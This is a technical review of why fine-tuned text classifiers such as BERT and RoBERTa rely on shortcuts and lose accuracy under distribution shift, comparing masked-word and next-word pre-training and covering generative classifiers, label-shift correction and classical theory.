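The loss function helps explain why a model settles for a rule that is wrong in some of the training examples. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. With two labels, the strength with which an example pushes the model's score in the right direction is

push = 1 − p

An example that the model gets right with 99% confidence therefore has a fiftieth of the influence it had when the model was guessing.

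The counts for the shared-words rule show what this does. Imagine a model that has learned only to detect overlap, so that it gives all 2,419 pairs the same probability q of being true. The 2,158 true pairs push q up and the 261 others push it down, until

2,158 × (1 − q) = 261 × q

which gives q ≈ 0.89. The model could still do better by learning about word order, which would help on every pair. But the total push towards doing so has fallen from about 1,210, when q was 0.5, to about 466. It falls further if the model finds another way to handle the exceptions. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a second shortcut would take care of half of them. A large network can simply memorise the rest. By then nearly all the pairs have a small loss, and little remains to teach the model word order.

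*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect (the gradient is the set of pushes on the model's parameters). It analyses a case where one feature appears in every example of a class and a second appears in only some of them. Either feature is enough to identify the class, but the network never becomes confident about examples that have only the second one. So starvation can affect even a fully reliable feature if the network learns another one faster. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates this with two classes of points on a plane. A small network used both horizontal and vertical position when horizontal position alone was almost enough to separate the classes. After a slight shift of the points made horizontal position fully sufficient, the network ignored vertical position. Li, Kumar and Pathak found that in a discriminative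 text classifier, the gradient from majority examples in CivilComments quickly vanished.

A competing explanation is that the model would rely on the shortcut even with plenty of time to learn. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) describes a simple task in which one feature always predicts the label and a shortcut usually does. The training loss fell to about 10⁻⁹, so training had not stalled, yet the model still used the shortcut for most examples and memorised the others. The paper attributes this to a bias towards the classifier with the largest margin, meaning the widest gap between the two classes relative to the size of the weights. A shortcut with large values can widen the gap with only small weights.

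If the problem is only a weak gradient, longer training may eventually teach the model the better feature, but it would not remove a preference for large margins.

### Why a few counterexamples matter

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found that longer training does help BERT, and that the benefit comes from a very small part of the training data. They fine-tuned models on MNLI for 20 epochs and tested them on HANS. They also trained models to recognise paraphrases on QQP and tested them on PAWS, which contains pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped. Scores are percentage accuracies averaged over five runs.

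| Model | MNLI (ID) | HANS (OOD) | QQP (ID) | PAWS (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pre-training | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pre-training clearly helps on HANS, but not reliably on PAWS. One might expect the benefit to come from the variety of text in pre-training. Tu and colleagues argue instead that pre-trained models are better at learning from the rare training examples that contradict a shortcut. They count 727 pairs in MNLI, out of 393,000, where the hypothesis does not follow even though the premise contains all its words. (McCoy and colleagues counted 261, presumably because they matched words differently.)

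To check, they removed non-entailed pairs from MNLI, starting with those that had the most overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell for every model. Once they had removed 6.4%, apparently of the whole training set, most of the pre-trained models were no better than models without pre-training. Removing the same number of randomly chosen examples made no difference. But 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, far more than 727, so pairs with high but incomplete overlap probably also help.

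The equivalent experiment on QQP is more striking. Tu and colleagues first raised BERT-base's accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9% by training it on several related datasets at once. They then removed 228 of QQP's 364,000 pairs, all non-paraphrases whose two sentences use the same words, and accuracy on PAWS fell to 38.2%. Removing 228 random pairs instead lowered it only to 44.3%. Accuracy on QQP itself was 91.3% in all three cases, so testing on QQP alone would not have revealed the drop.

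Counterexamples mostly help with other examples of the same kind. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples in MNLI resemble the first category of HANS, and BERT-base did best on that category, with 75.8% accuracy, compared with 59.1% and 52.7% on the other two. Models also seem to need more examples for PAWS than for HANS. With nearly 12,000 training pairs from each, the models soon reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, where the sentences are more than twice as long.

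BERT also learns slowly from counterexamples. Its accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The loss on the counterexamples took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. This fits a weak gradient better than a fixed preference for the shortcut, at least for BERT on this task. However, Medina-Alias and Şimşek found that further training made T5 worse on later tweets, perhaps because those tweets differed from the training data in ways that the rare training examples did not cover.

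Tu and colleagues tested only BERT and RoBERTa, which limits how much their results can tell us about generative versus discriminative models. They show that pre-training matters, but not whether predicting the next word would make a model better or worse at learning from counterexamples.

Larger and newer models can still pick up misleading patterns from fine-tuning. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) tests Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. In one instruction-following task, the researchers used DPO, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. Average accuracy fell from 40.1% to 37.1% when the misleading pattern was in 90% of the training data instead of 10%. The largest model lost 4.2 points and the smallest 1.6, so size gave no protection here. These losses are small, however, and the models wrote answers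 rather than classifying text.

### Damage to pre-trained features

A model that uses no shortcuts could still lose accuracy because of how fine-tuning changes its features. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that fine-tuning adjusts the features of inputs like the training data but changes the features of other inputs less.

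Suppose pre-training has produced a feature that measures praise. It equals a + b, where a is praise typical of film reviews ("superbly acted") and b is praise typical of phone reviews ("lasts all day"). The correct sentiment score is 2a + 2b, so the head only needs to multiply the feature by 2. The training reviews are all about films, so b is always zero in the training data.

| Training method | Feature after training | Head | Score for film praise | Score for phone praise |
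|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | a + b | 2 | 2a | 2b |
| Everything at once | 1.60a + b | 1.25 | 2a | 1.25b |

If only the head changes, it learns to multiply by 2, which is also right for phones. In full fine-tuning, the head starts at zero and changes together with the feature. Because b is zero in every training review, training doesn't change its weight in the feature. The weight on a grows, so the head learns to multiply by less than 2. (These numbers are for a squared-error loss and very small training steps.) The classifier is perfect on film reviews but undervalues praise for phones. A phone review with nothing but praise would still get a positive score, but one that praises the battery and calls the design "awful", a word common in film reviews, might not.

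Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. If the pre-trained features are good and the new inputs vary in directions absent from the training data, fine-tuning has a higher OOD error than training the head alone. This holds throughout training, so stopping early does not solve the problem. To fix this, they train the head first and then fine-tune the whole model. In the example above, the head would already be 2 when full fine-tuning began, so the loss would be zero and the weights would not change.

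They tested the idea on ten distribution shifts, all with images. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Training method | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Results varied widely around the average. Training only the head beat full fine-tuning by 18 to 24 points on three of the ten test sets and by less than 6 points on five others. It did worse on the remaining two, whose creators had designed them to resemble the training data closely.

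Kumar and colleagues also measured how far the features moved in one dataset of animal photographs. Full fine-tuning moved them by an average of 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. The ID features moved more, as predicted, but the difference was small, whereas in the linear theory some OOD features don't move at all. Training the head first reduced the movement to about 0.001 for both. These results support the remedy more strongly than the exact explanation.

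#### The test on text

Yang and colleagues tried the three methods in GLUE-X, using RoBERTa-base on MNLI. Training only the head gave lower accuracy than full fine-tuning on in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. Training the head first and then the whole model was slightly better than full fine-tuning.

They suggest that frozen features work less well for text because language tasks are more complex. A more specific reason may be that RoBERTa's features don't meet the conditions of the theory. RoBERTa's pre-training left out BERT's second task, predicting whether one passage follows another, so the summary vector may contain little about how two sentences are related. A single layer on top cannot recover missing information. On images, by contrast, the frozen features were good enough that training only the head lowered ID accuracy by just two points.

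The GLUE-X result is therefore good evidence against training only the head on MNLI, but it doesn't rule out feature distortion in text. The theory predicts the small improvement from the two-step method, though with one task and one model it could also be chance. The theory gets some support from CivilComments, where Teney and colleagues found that freezing BERT-tiny nearly removed the trade-off between ID and worst-group accuracy. Frozen features may work better for sentiment and toxicity than for inference, because those tasks depend less on comparing sentences.

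Feature distortion could also affect comparisons between kinds of model. BERT and GPT-2 usually start fine-tuning with a random head, which causes the distortion in the theory. T5 writes its label as a word, using its pre-trained output layer. This might help explain T5's low decay in GLUE-X, but none of these experiments tests that explanation. If it is right, the advantage would come from answering with a word, not from generative pre-training, and a BERT that filled in a label word might share it.

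### The size of the shift

Yang and colleagues report that models lose more accuracy when the new data is further from the training data, although CoLA, where the loss was largest, does not fit this pattern. They measured distance by word overlap and by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares sentence vectors. If k is a function that measures how similar two vectors are, then

MMD² = average k within the ID data + average k within the OOD data − 2 × average k between the two

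One reason distance can mislead is that neither word overlap between datasets nor MMD uses the labels, so reversing every label in a test set would change neither measure. HANS, for example, resembles MNLI in its wording but not in its labels. McCoy and colleagues wrote short, simple sentences and used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the same grammatical constructions. In MNLI, high word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis nearly always means that the hypothesis is true, while in HANS it does not help predict the label.

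The direction of a shift matters as well as its size. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the error of a one-layer Transformer that learns a regression task from examples in its prompt. The error depends on how each new feature lines up with all the training features. Even when the old and new features span the same space, the model can do no better than guessing on some inputs. A fine-tuned BERT is a different case, but the result shows that even in a very simple model, a single measure of distance can be insufficient to predict the error.

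### Do robust models rely on the same words as people?

If shortcuts cause much of the loss, one might expect the most accurate models to rely on the words that people consider important. Yang and colleagues tested this on reviews from IMDb, Yelp and Amazon. Two annotators, who agreed well with each other, marked the words that justified each label. To identify the words the models relied on, Yang and colleagues removed short phrases and measured how much the score for the correct label fell. They then computed an F1 score for the overlap between the two sets of words.

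Across the nineteen models, the correlation between overlap and OOD accuracy on sentiment is only about 0.25, and it is almost zero without the smallest GPT-2, which scored low on both. RoBERTa-large had the lowest overlap, at 11.5 out of 100, but its OOD accuracy was 93.1%. ELECTRA-small had the highest overlap, at 20.5, and an accuracy of 89.4%.

This doesn't show that RoBERTa-large relies on shortcuts. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", removing either may hardly change the model's score even if it uses both words, so the method can miss words that matter. The result also depends on the task. On inference, with human explanations from the e-SNLI dataset, RoBERTa-large had the second-highest overlap, at 34.9, but the scores ranged only from 30.9 to 35.0. HANS is a better way to detect a shortcut because each rule predicts which answers the model will get wrong.

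## Whether the pre-training objective matters when data and size are held equal

In GLUE-X, BERT-base lost 21.9% of its score out of distribution and the smallest GPT-2 lost 22.9%. BERT learned by predicting masked words and GPT-2 by predicting the next word, but the models also differ in many other ways. The one-point difference is therefore weak evidence about the objectives, and even a much larger difference could have other explanations.

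### Differences between the model families

The table compares the main models at base size (for GPT-2, the smallest version).

| Model | Objective | Attention | Pre-training text | Vocabulary | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | masked words; whether one passage follows another | both directions | 16 GB | 30,000 | 109 million |
| RoBERTa | masked words | both directions | 160 GB | 50,000 | 125 million |
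| ELECTRA | replaced words | both directions | 16 GB or about ten times as much, depending on the version | 30,000 | 109 million |
| GPT-2 | next word | left to right | 8 million web pages | 50,000 | 124 million |
| BART | restoring damaged text | both directions, then left to right | 160 GB | 50,000 | 139 million |
| T5 | missing pieces of text | both directions, then left to right | about 750 GB, plus labelled examples | 32,000 | 223 million |

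The attention pattern probably matters most in tasks with two sentences. GPT-2's vectors for the premise can't contain any information about the hypothesis, because the hypothesis comes later, whereas BERT's can. The vocabulary affects how a model splits rare words and how many parameters it has. RoBERTa-base has 15 million more parameters than BERT-base, nearly all of them in the vectors for its 20,000 extra tokens.

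Training length varies even more than size. Clark and colleagues estimate that RoBERTa-large took about 17 times as much computation to pre-train as BERT-large, though the two are almost the same size.

### Pairs that differ in fewer ways

RoBERTa keeps BERT's masked-word objective and attention pattern but changes the data, vocabulary and training recipe. Its out-of-distribution decay in GLUE-X is 2.5 points lower than BERT's at both base and large size, while the generative and discriminative class means differ by 0.6 points. Changes that keep the main objective the same can evidently matter more than whether a model is generative or discriminative.

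Most of RoBERTa's out-of-distribution (OOD) lead over BERT can be expected from its higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Across the nineteen GLUE-X models, each extra point of ID accuracy is associated with about 1.2 extra points of OOD accuracy. RoBERTa-base is 3.2 points ahead of BERT-base on ID data, so its expected OOD lead is 3.8 points, and its actual lead is 4.6. For the large models, the expected OOD lead is 5.5 points and the actual lead is 5.8.

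Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that RoBERTa's larger and more varied data made it more robust. The GLUE-X scores are consistent with that, but they can't separate the effect of the data's variety from the effects of its amount or the longer training.

Clark and colleagues came closer to separating the training recipe from the objective, though only for ordinary test accuracy. They trained a new BERT-large on ten times the original data with nearly four times the computation, and it averaged 87.2 on GLUE, compared with 84.0 for the original. An ELECTRA of the same size, trained with the same data and computation, scored 89.0. The new recipe therefore added 3.2 points and the new objective added 1.8. The 1.8 may be slightly too high, because a RoBERTa-large trained with similar computation scored 87.9, which suggests that their BERT could have been better.

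#### Which ELECTRA shares BERT's data

ELECTRA-base and BERT-base appear well matched, and their decays in GLUE-X differ by only 0.8 points. For their main experiments, Clark and colleagues trained the small and base ELECTRA models on BERT's data, 3.3 billion tokens from Wikipedia and a collection of books. They trained the large model on XLNet's data, which adds web pages and news for a total of 33 billion tokens.

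However, they also trained small and base versions on XLNet's data and for much longer, with four million training steps for the base version instead of 766,000. Yang and colleagues took their models from Hugging Face, where Google's *electra release* has one ELECTRA of each size. Google's public small and base models are the longer-trained ones. Keras' documentation page, *ElectraBackbone model*, lists only Wikipedia and the book collection as the base model's data, but this is probably a mistake carried over from the paper's main experiments.

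The ELECTRA-base in GLUE-X was probably trained on ten times as much data as BERT-base, with five times the computation. RoBERTa-base also had ten times BERT's data, and its decay was 2.5 points lower. If anything, ELECTRA-base gained surprisingly little from its extra training.

The large models allow a better comparison, because three of them had similar amounts of data and computation:

| Model | Objective | Pre-training data | Computation (BERT-large = 1) | Decay in GLUE-X |
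|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-large | replaced words | XLNet's | 16 | 16.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | masked words | similar to XLNet's | 17 | 18.5% |
| XLNet-large | next word, in shuffled order | XLNet's | 21 | 19.7% |
| BERT-large | masked words; whether one passage follows another | BERT's | 1 | 21.0% |

 

On its own, this table favours ELECTRA's discriminative objective, but CoLA and QQP account for about two thirds of ELECTRA-large's OOD lead over XLNet-large, and CoLA alone accounts for half of its lead over RoBERTa-large. Clark and colleagues had noticed that ELECTRA does especially well on CoLA, and they point out that finding ungrammatical sentences resembles finding replaced words, so the advantage may be specific to tasks like CoLA. It also reverses at base size, where ELECTRA's decay is 1.7 points higher than RoBERTa's. With one fine-tuning run per model and task, either result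 could be partly due to chance.

#### What ELECTRA's objective changes

Even where ELECTRA's objective helps, the main reason may not be that it is discriminative. Clark and colleagues also trained base-size models on BERT's data with objectives between BERT's and ELECTRA's. One of these replaced words with plausible substitutes, as in ELECTRA, but required the model to predict the original word at every position, which makes it generative in their sense of the term.

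| Objective | Learns from | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's masked words | 15% of tokens | 82.2 |
| Replaced words, predicting the originals | 15% of tokens | 82.4 |
| ELECTRA's, restricted | 15% of tokens | 82.4 |
| Replaced words, predicting the originals | all tokens | 84.3 |
| ELECTRA's | all tokens | 85.0 |

Models trained with generative and discriminative objectives score the same when both learn from 15% of the tokens, but the discriminative model leads by 0.7 points when both learn from all of them. Learning from every token accounts for most of ELECTRA's 2.8-point lead over BERT. These are again ordinary test scores, each the median of ten fine-tuning runs.

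### Encoders and decoders trained alike

Two sets of models from 2025 allow a much more direct comparison of masked-word and next-word training. *Seq vs Seq* introduced Ettin, which has an encoder and a decoder at each of six sizes. The two models in each pair have the same design, data and training recipe, and differ only in the objective (masked words for the encoder, next words for the decoder) and the attention pattern. Every pair trained on about two trillion tokens except the largest, which trained on a third of that.

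The researchers then trained each finished model on the other objective, using 50 billion tokens for most model sizes. The table gives MNLI accuracy in per cent.

| Parameters | Encoder | Decoder | Decoder, then masked words | Encoder, then next words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 78.8 |
| 32 million | 83.4 | 80.4 | 80.9 | 82.6 |
| 68 million | 87.0 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.8 |
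| 150 million | 89.2 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 86.8 |
| 400 million | 91.3 | 88.2 | 87.6 | 89.4 |
| 1 billion | 91.8 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 90.5 |

The encoders scored 1.9 to 3.6 points higher than the decoders at every size. Further training on masked words hardly helped the decoders, and it made the two largest slightly worse. The encoders lost some accuracy after further training on next-word prediction, but they remained more accurate than the original decoders at every size, so they kept some benefit from masked-word training. The extra training alone probably doesn't explain this, since the decoders got the same amount and gained almost nothing.

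MNLI is the only classification task on which the researchers compared all four kinds of model. They report the best result from a search over fine-tuning settings and give no spread across random seeds, so differences of a few tenths of a point may not be meaningful.

In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025), Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues trained 38 models on up to 100 billion tokens in their main comparison, giving every model the same text in the same order. They fine-tuned each model with five random seeds. The table compares models trained to predict masked words, with 40% of the tokens masked, to models trained to predict the next word.

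| Parameters | SST-2, masked | SST-2, next | QQP, masked | QQP, next | MNLI, masked | MNLI, next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210 million | 90.4 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 83.8 | 78.7 | 74.6 |
| 610 million | 91.4 | 91.1 | 87.0 | 84.1 | 82.6 | 75.5 |
| 1 billion | 92.9 | 92.5 | 87.4 | 83.7 | 84.4 | 71.9 |

The objective makes almost no difference for sentiment, but it matters for the two tasks that compare sentences. On MNLI, the masked-word models' lead grows from 4 points to 12.5, and the largest next-word model is the worst of the three.

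Fine-tuning may explain part of this gap. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues let every model attend in both directions during fine-tuning, so the next-word models had to learn a new attention pattern as well as a new task. Training stopped after 1,000 steps of 32 examples, which is less than a tenth of MNLI. In Ettin, where fine-tuning on MNLI lasted up to four passes through the data, the gap at a billion parameters was only 1.9 points.

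#### The effect of training length

Which objective performs better also depends on how far pre-training has progressed. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested their 610-million-parameter models at several points in pre-training. After 5,000 steps, or about 12 billion tokens, the next-word model averaged 78.6% on the three classification tasks and the masked-word model averaged 72.5%. The masked-word model was slightly ahead after 10,000 steps, and after 40,000 it led 86.4% to 83.5%. The next-word model probably led early because next-word prediction, like ELECTRA's objective, learns from every token.

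The next-word models were also less sensitive to the learning rate during fine-tuning, so a study that uses one learning rate for every model could favour them.

The two groups disagree about further training. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a next-word model and a masked-word model for 22,000 more steps on masked-word prediction, and the next-word model ended up significantly better at classification. When the total number of steps was fixed, using the first quarter for next-word training and the rest for masked-word training also reliably beat masked-word training alone.

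Both groups used about 50 billion tokens of further training, so the amount doesn't explain their disagreement. Those tokens were about a third of the total in one study but about a fortieth for most of the Ettin models. *Seq vs Seq* attributes the other group's result to its shorter pre-training, in which next-word prediction's faster start still matters. The scores at 5,000 steps make this plausible, though the two groups also used different data and slightly different masked-word objectives.

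### What the paired models reveal about distribution shift

Neither group measured how much accuracy its classifiers lose under distribution shift. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested each classifier on data from the same source as its training data, and for MNLI they chose the test set whose genres match the training set.

Their retrieval experiments, in which a model ranks passages by how well they answer a query, come closest. They fine-tuned the models on MS MARCO, which has queries from Bing, and also tested them on Natural Questions, which has queries from Google, and on MLDR, which has long documents. The table shows how many points the masked-word models were ahead on a ranking score out of 100.

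| Parameters | MS MARCO (ID) | Natural Questions (OOD) | MLDR (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 million | 2.9 | −0.7 | 6.6 |
| 610 million | 1.8 | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 1 billion | 0.6 | −0.8 | 4.1 |

The next-word models held up better on Natural Questions and worse on long documents than they did on MS MARCO, at all three sizes. If classification works the same way, which objective is more robust depends on the kind of shift. But many scores have a margin of error of about half a point to a point, so the pattern on Natural Questions is much less certain than the one on long documents.

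Some evidence also suggests that the objective affects which associations a model learns from the same text. When the Ettin models filled in a pronoun in sentences about people's occupations, the encoders chose gender-neutral pronouns more often than the decoders, though both favoured male pronouns over female ones. This test involved no fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether one kind of model would learn more shortcuts from labelled examples.

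### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a test of such paired models on classification under distribution shift. Researchers could run one fairly simply by fine-tuning both models in each pair on SST-2 and MNLI, then testing them on reviews from other sites, inference data from other sources, and HANS.

Researchers comparing the two objectives would have to account for the encoders' higher ID accuracy on MNLI. They could fine-tune each model on training sets of several sizes, as Liu, Kumar and colleagues did, and compare OOD accuracy where ID accuracy is equal. SST-2 needs less adjustment because the two objectives are nearly tied on it.

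The number of fine-tuning runs matters too. On the most variable category of HANS, McCoy and colleagues found a standard deviation of 12 points between runs of the same model. At that level, researchers would need about 90 runs per model for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. On a test with a standard deviation of one point, 16 runs per model would give the same chance of detecting a 1-point difference. Even the larger number is feasible. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did about 15,000 fine-tuning runs in about 9,000 GPU hours, or 36 minutes per run, so 90 runs for each of six models would take about 320 GPU hours. Repeating the pre-training to check whether chance affected the results would take far more computation, so consistency across model sizes would have to serve as a partial substitute.

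Both groups have released their models, but about 1% of Ettin's pre-training text comes from Flan, a collection of labelled tasks rewritten as instructions, which includes SST-2, MNLI and IMDb. The encoder and decoder in each pair were trained on the same text, but they might not learn equally well from a label that follows a review, which could bias the comparison. Since the Ettin data is public, researchers could at least check which test examples it contains.

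Finally, the experiment would not fully separate the objective from the attention pattern. Next-word prediction requires left-to-right attention, because a model that could attend to the next word would only have to copy it. Masked-word prediction works with left-to-right or bidirectional attention, so a third model that predicts masked words with left-to-right attention would help separate the two factors. If it were as robust as the encoder, the attention pattern would probably not be causing any difference between the encoder and decoder. All three models would still predict the label from the text, so the result would not apply to classifiers that score the text under each label.

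## How a generative classifier works and when theory favours it

Nearly all the classifiers described so far predict the label from the text. A generative classifier instead estimates how probable the text is under each label.

### Scoring a text under each label

Li, Kumar and Pathak built such a classifier from a left-to-right language model. They replaced the usual start-of-text token with a special token for the text's label, and otherwise trained the model as usual to predict each next word. The model therefore learned which words tend to follow each label. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues report that Yogatama and colleagues used the same arrangement with LSTMs in 2017.

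To classify a new text, the program puts one label's token in front of it, runs the model and adds up the log probabilities of all the words. It repeats this for every other label. It then adds the log of each label's prior, which is the share of texts that have that label, and chooses the label with the highest total:

score(y) = log p(y) + Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | y, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum over the words is log p(x|y). By Bayes' rule, p(y|x) equals p(x|y) × p(y) / p(x). Since p(x) is the same for every label, the label with the highest score is also the most probable.

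Here are some invented log probabilities for "The plot drags. The acting is superb."

| Tokens | After the positive label | After the negative label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| plot | −3.0 | −2.6 | −0.4 |
| drags | −6.5 | −4.8 | −1.7 |
| superb | −3.4 | −6.6 | +3.2 |
| the other six tokens | −8.1 | −8.1 | 0 |
| Whole review | −21.0 | −22.1 | +1.1 |

The review is about three times (e^1.1) as probable after the positive label as after the negative one. If the two labels are equally common, the probability that the review is positive is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75.

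The two totals differ by only about 5%, because most of what makes a review probable, such as its grammar, is the same under both labels. The model still has to learn these shared features, but not well enough to write good reviews, because the classification depends only on which label's score is higher. In one of Li, Kumar and Pathak's experiments with photographs of faces, a generative classifier reached 90% accuracy, averaged over the labels, even though the faces it generated had obvious flaws.

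The method is slow when there are many labels, because it needs one pass through the model for each label. Classifying sentiment as positive or negative takes two passes, while sorting customer requests into 150 types takes 150. A discriminative classifier needs one pass in either case.

Some researchers also leave out the prior. Li, Kumar and Pathak include it in their general algorithm, but their text classifier picks the label under which the text has the lowest loss. This treats all labels as equally common, which is far from true in CivilComments, where most comments are harmless.

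### Correcting for label shift

If only one review in ten is positive, as in the earlier example of a notorious flop, the probabilities of the words stay the same and only the prior changes. The probability that the review above is positive becomes

(0.1 × 3) / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.25

and the classifier now answers "negative". Nobody has to retrain it.

The same correction works for discriminative classifiers, so it is not an advantage specific to generative ones. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, give a formula that multiplies each label's probability by its new prior, divides by its old prior, and rescales the results to add up to one. If a discriminative classifier gave the review a 0.75 probability of being positive, the values before rescaling would be 0.75 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.15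 for positive and 0.25 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.45 for negative. Rescaling turns 0.15 into 0.25, the same answer as before.

Engineers seldom know the new priors, but they can estimate them from unlabelled text using an algorithm Saerens and colleagues published in 2002. Suppose a classifier trained on balanced data gives 300 of 1,000 new reviews a 0.75 probability of being positive and the other 700 a 0.25 probability. The average, 0.40, is the first estimate of the new prior. Correcting every probability with that prior and averaging again gives 0.33, and the next round gives 0.28. The estimate eventually settles at 0.10. Alexandari and colleagues proved that the algorithm can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one, because the function it maximises has none.

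The correction requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 75% of the reviews given a 0.75 probability of being positive are positive. Neural networks' probabilities are often poorly calibrated. Alexandari and colleagues therefore calibrated them on held-out labelled data before applying the correction, with a separate adjustment for each label, and this combination beat two other methods on image datasets. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still describes it as the best-performing method. Generative classifiers need calibration too, because small errors in the probabilities of individual words can add up over a long text.

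On text, the correction without labels has helped modestly. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, resampled five text datasets so that only the label frequencies changed. They tested Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for any set of options without training on the task. The correction reduced the average gap between Jev's confidence and its accuracy by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech, with no significant change on the other three datasets. The hate speech gap had been about 28 points before any shift, so nearly all of it remained. Recalibrating on labelled examples helped much more.

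Both kinds of correction also assume that p(x|y) stays fixed. Alexandari and colleagues give the example of an outbreak, where more people have a disease but it causes the same symptoms as before. A reviewer's opinion similarly causes the words of a review. But after a flop, reviewers may also start to write about the flop itself, and then the correction is only approximate.

### Pseudo-generative variants

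The joint probability of a text and its label can be factored in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y) × p(x|y) = p(x) × p(y|x)

A left-to-right model learns to predict the text from the label when the label comes first, and the label from the text when the label comes last. A perfect model would give the same answer either way, but real models can give different ones.

| Form | Training sequence | Probability behind the decision | Passes per text |
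|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | label, then text | the text after each label | one per label |
| Label last | text, then label | the label after the text | one |
| Masked label | text, then "The label is ___" | the label in the blank | one |

The two forms at the bottom are pseudo-generative. When the label comes last, the model still learns to predict every word of the text, but without knowing the label. That may give it better features, much as pre-training does. The classification depends on a single prediction at the end, and once a shortcut makes that prediction confident, the training signal for learning anything else about the label fades, as it does in BERT with a classification head. Li, Kumar and Pathak used this form to test whether learning to predict text is enough to make a classifier robust.

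In the masked form, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens at random during training and had the model fill in the label at test time. They also tested text diffusion, in which a model learns to restore a text whose words have been gradually replaced with masks. They count diffusion as generative rather than pseudo-generative, but at test time their diffusion model also fills in a masked label. It therefore estimates the probability of the label given the text, so a good result for it would not be evidence for scoring the text under each label.

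### The classical theory

Statisticians compared the two approaches long before language models existed. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is a generative classifier that assumes the examples of each label follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, with a different centre for each label but the same shape and spread. Logistic regression is its discriminative counterpart, and BERT's classification head is a version of it. LDA and logistic regression both separate two labels with a straight boundary, but LDA derives the boundary from the two distributions, while logistic regression fits it directly.

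In 1975, Efron showed that LDA makes better use of data when the clouds are bell-shaped. Lee and Wang, in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, restate his result in terms of excess error, the amount by which a classifier's error rate exceeds the lowest possible one. Excess error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples for both methods, but logistic regression is typically half to two thirds as efficient, so it would need 1,500 to 2,000 examples to match LDA trained on 1,000. LDA has this advantage because it assumes the clouds are bell-shaped, and logistic regression does not.

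That assumption is seldom true, and many researchers came to prefer discriminative classifiers. Vapnik advised researchers to "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step", and modelling the text is a more general problem than labelling it. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, argued that this preference was only partly justified. They compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, a generative classifier that treats all the features of an example as independent once the label is known. They concluded that, as training data grows, naive Bayes settles at a higher error rate than logistic regression but may reach that rate with much less data.

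The higher final error comes from the independence assumption. Suppose "special" and "effects" always occur together, and 60% of the reviews that contain them are negative. The odds of a negative label are then 1.5 to 1. Naive Bayes counts the two words as separate pieces of evidence and gets odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 69%. More data doesn't fix this. Logistic regression can split the weight between the two words, and with enough data it approaches the best linear classifier, so naive Bayes cannot have a lower final error.

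Naive Bayes can learn from few examples because it estimates each word's frequency separately. By a standard bound, about 565 examples of each label are enough to estimate the frequencies of 1,000 words to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. For 10,000 words, 680 are enough. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features, whereas for logistic regression it can grow in proportion to the number of features. Ng and Jordan also needed a condition to show that accurate frequencies give accurate labels, for example that a fixed share of the features are informative, so that small errors in the frequencies rarely change the predicted label.

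Ng and Jordan tested this on fifteen small datasets and mostly found the predicted pattern, with naive Bayes ahead at first and logistic regression later. Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, doubted that this pattern was reliable. By their count, six of the fifteen original results did not show logistic regression ending up ahead. Ng and Jordan had attributed such cases to a lack of training data.

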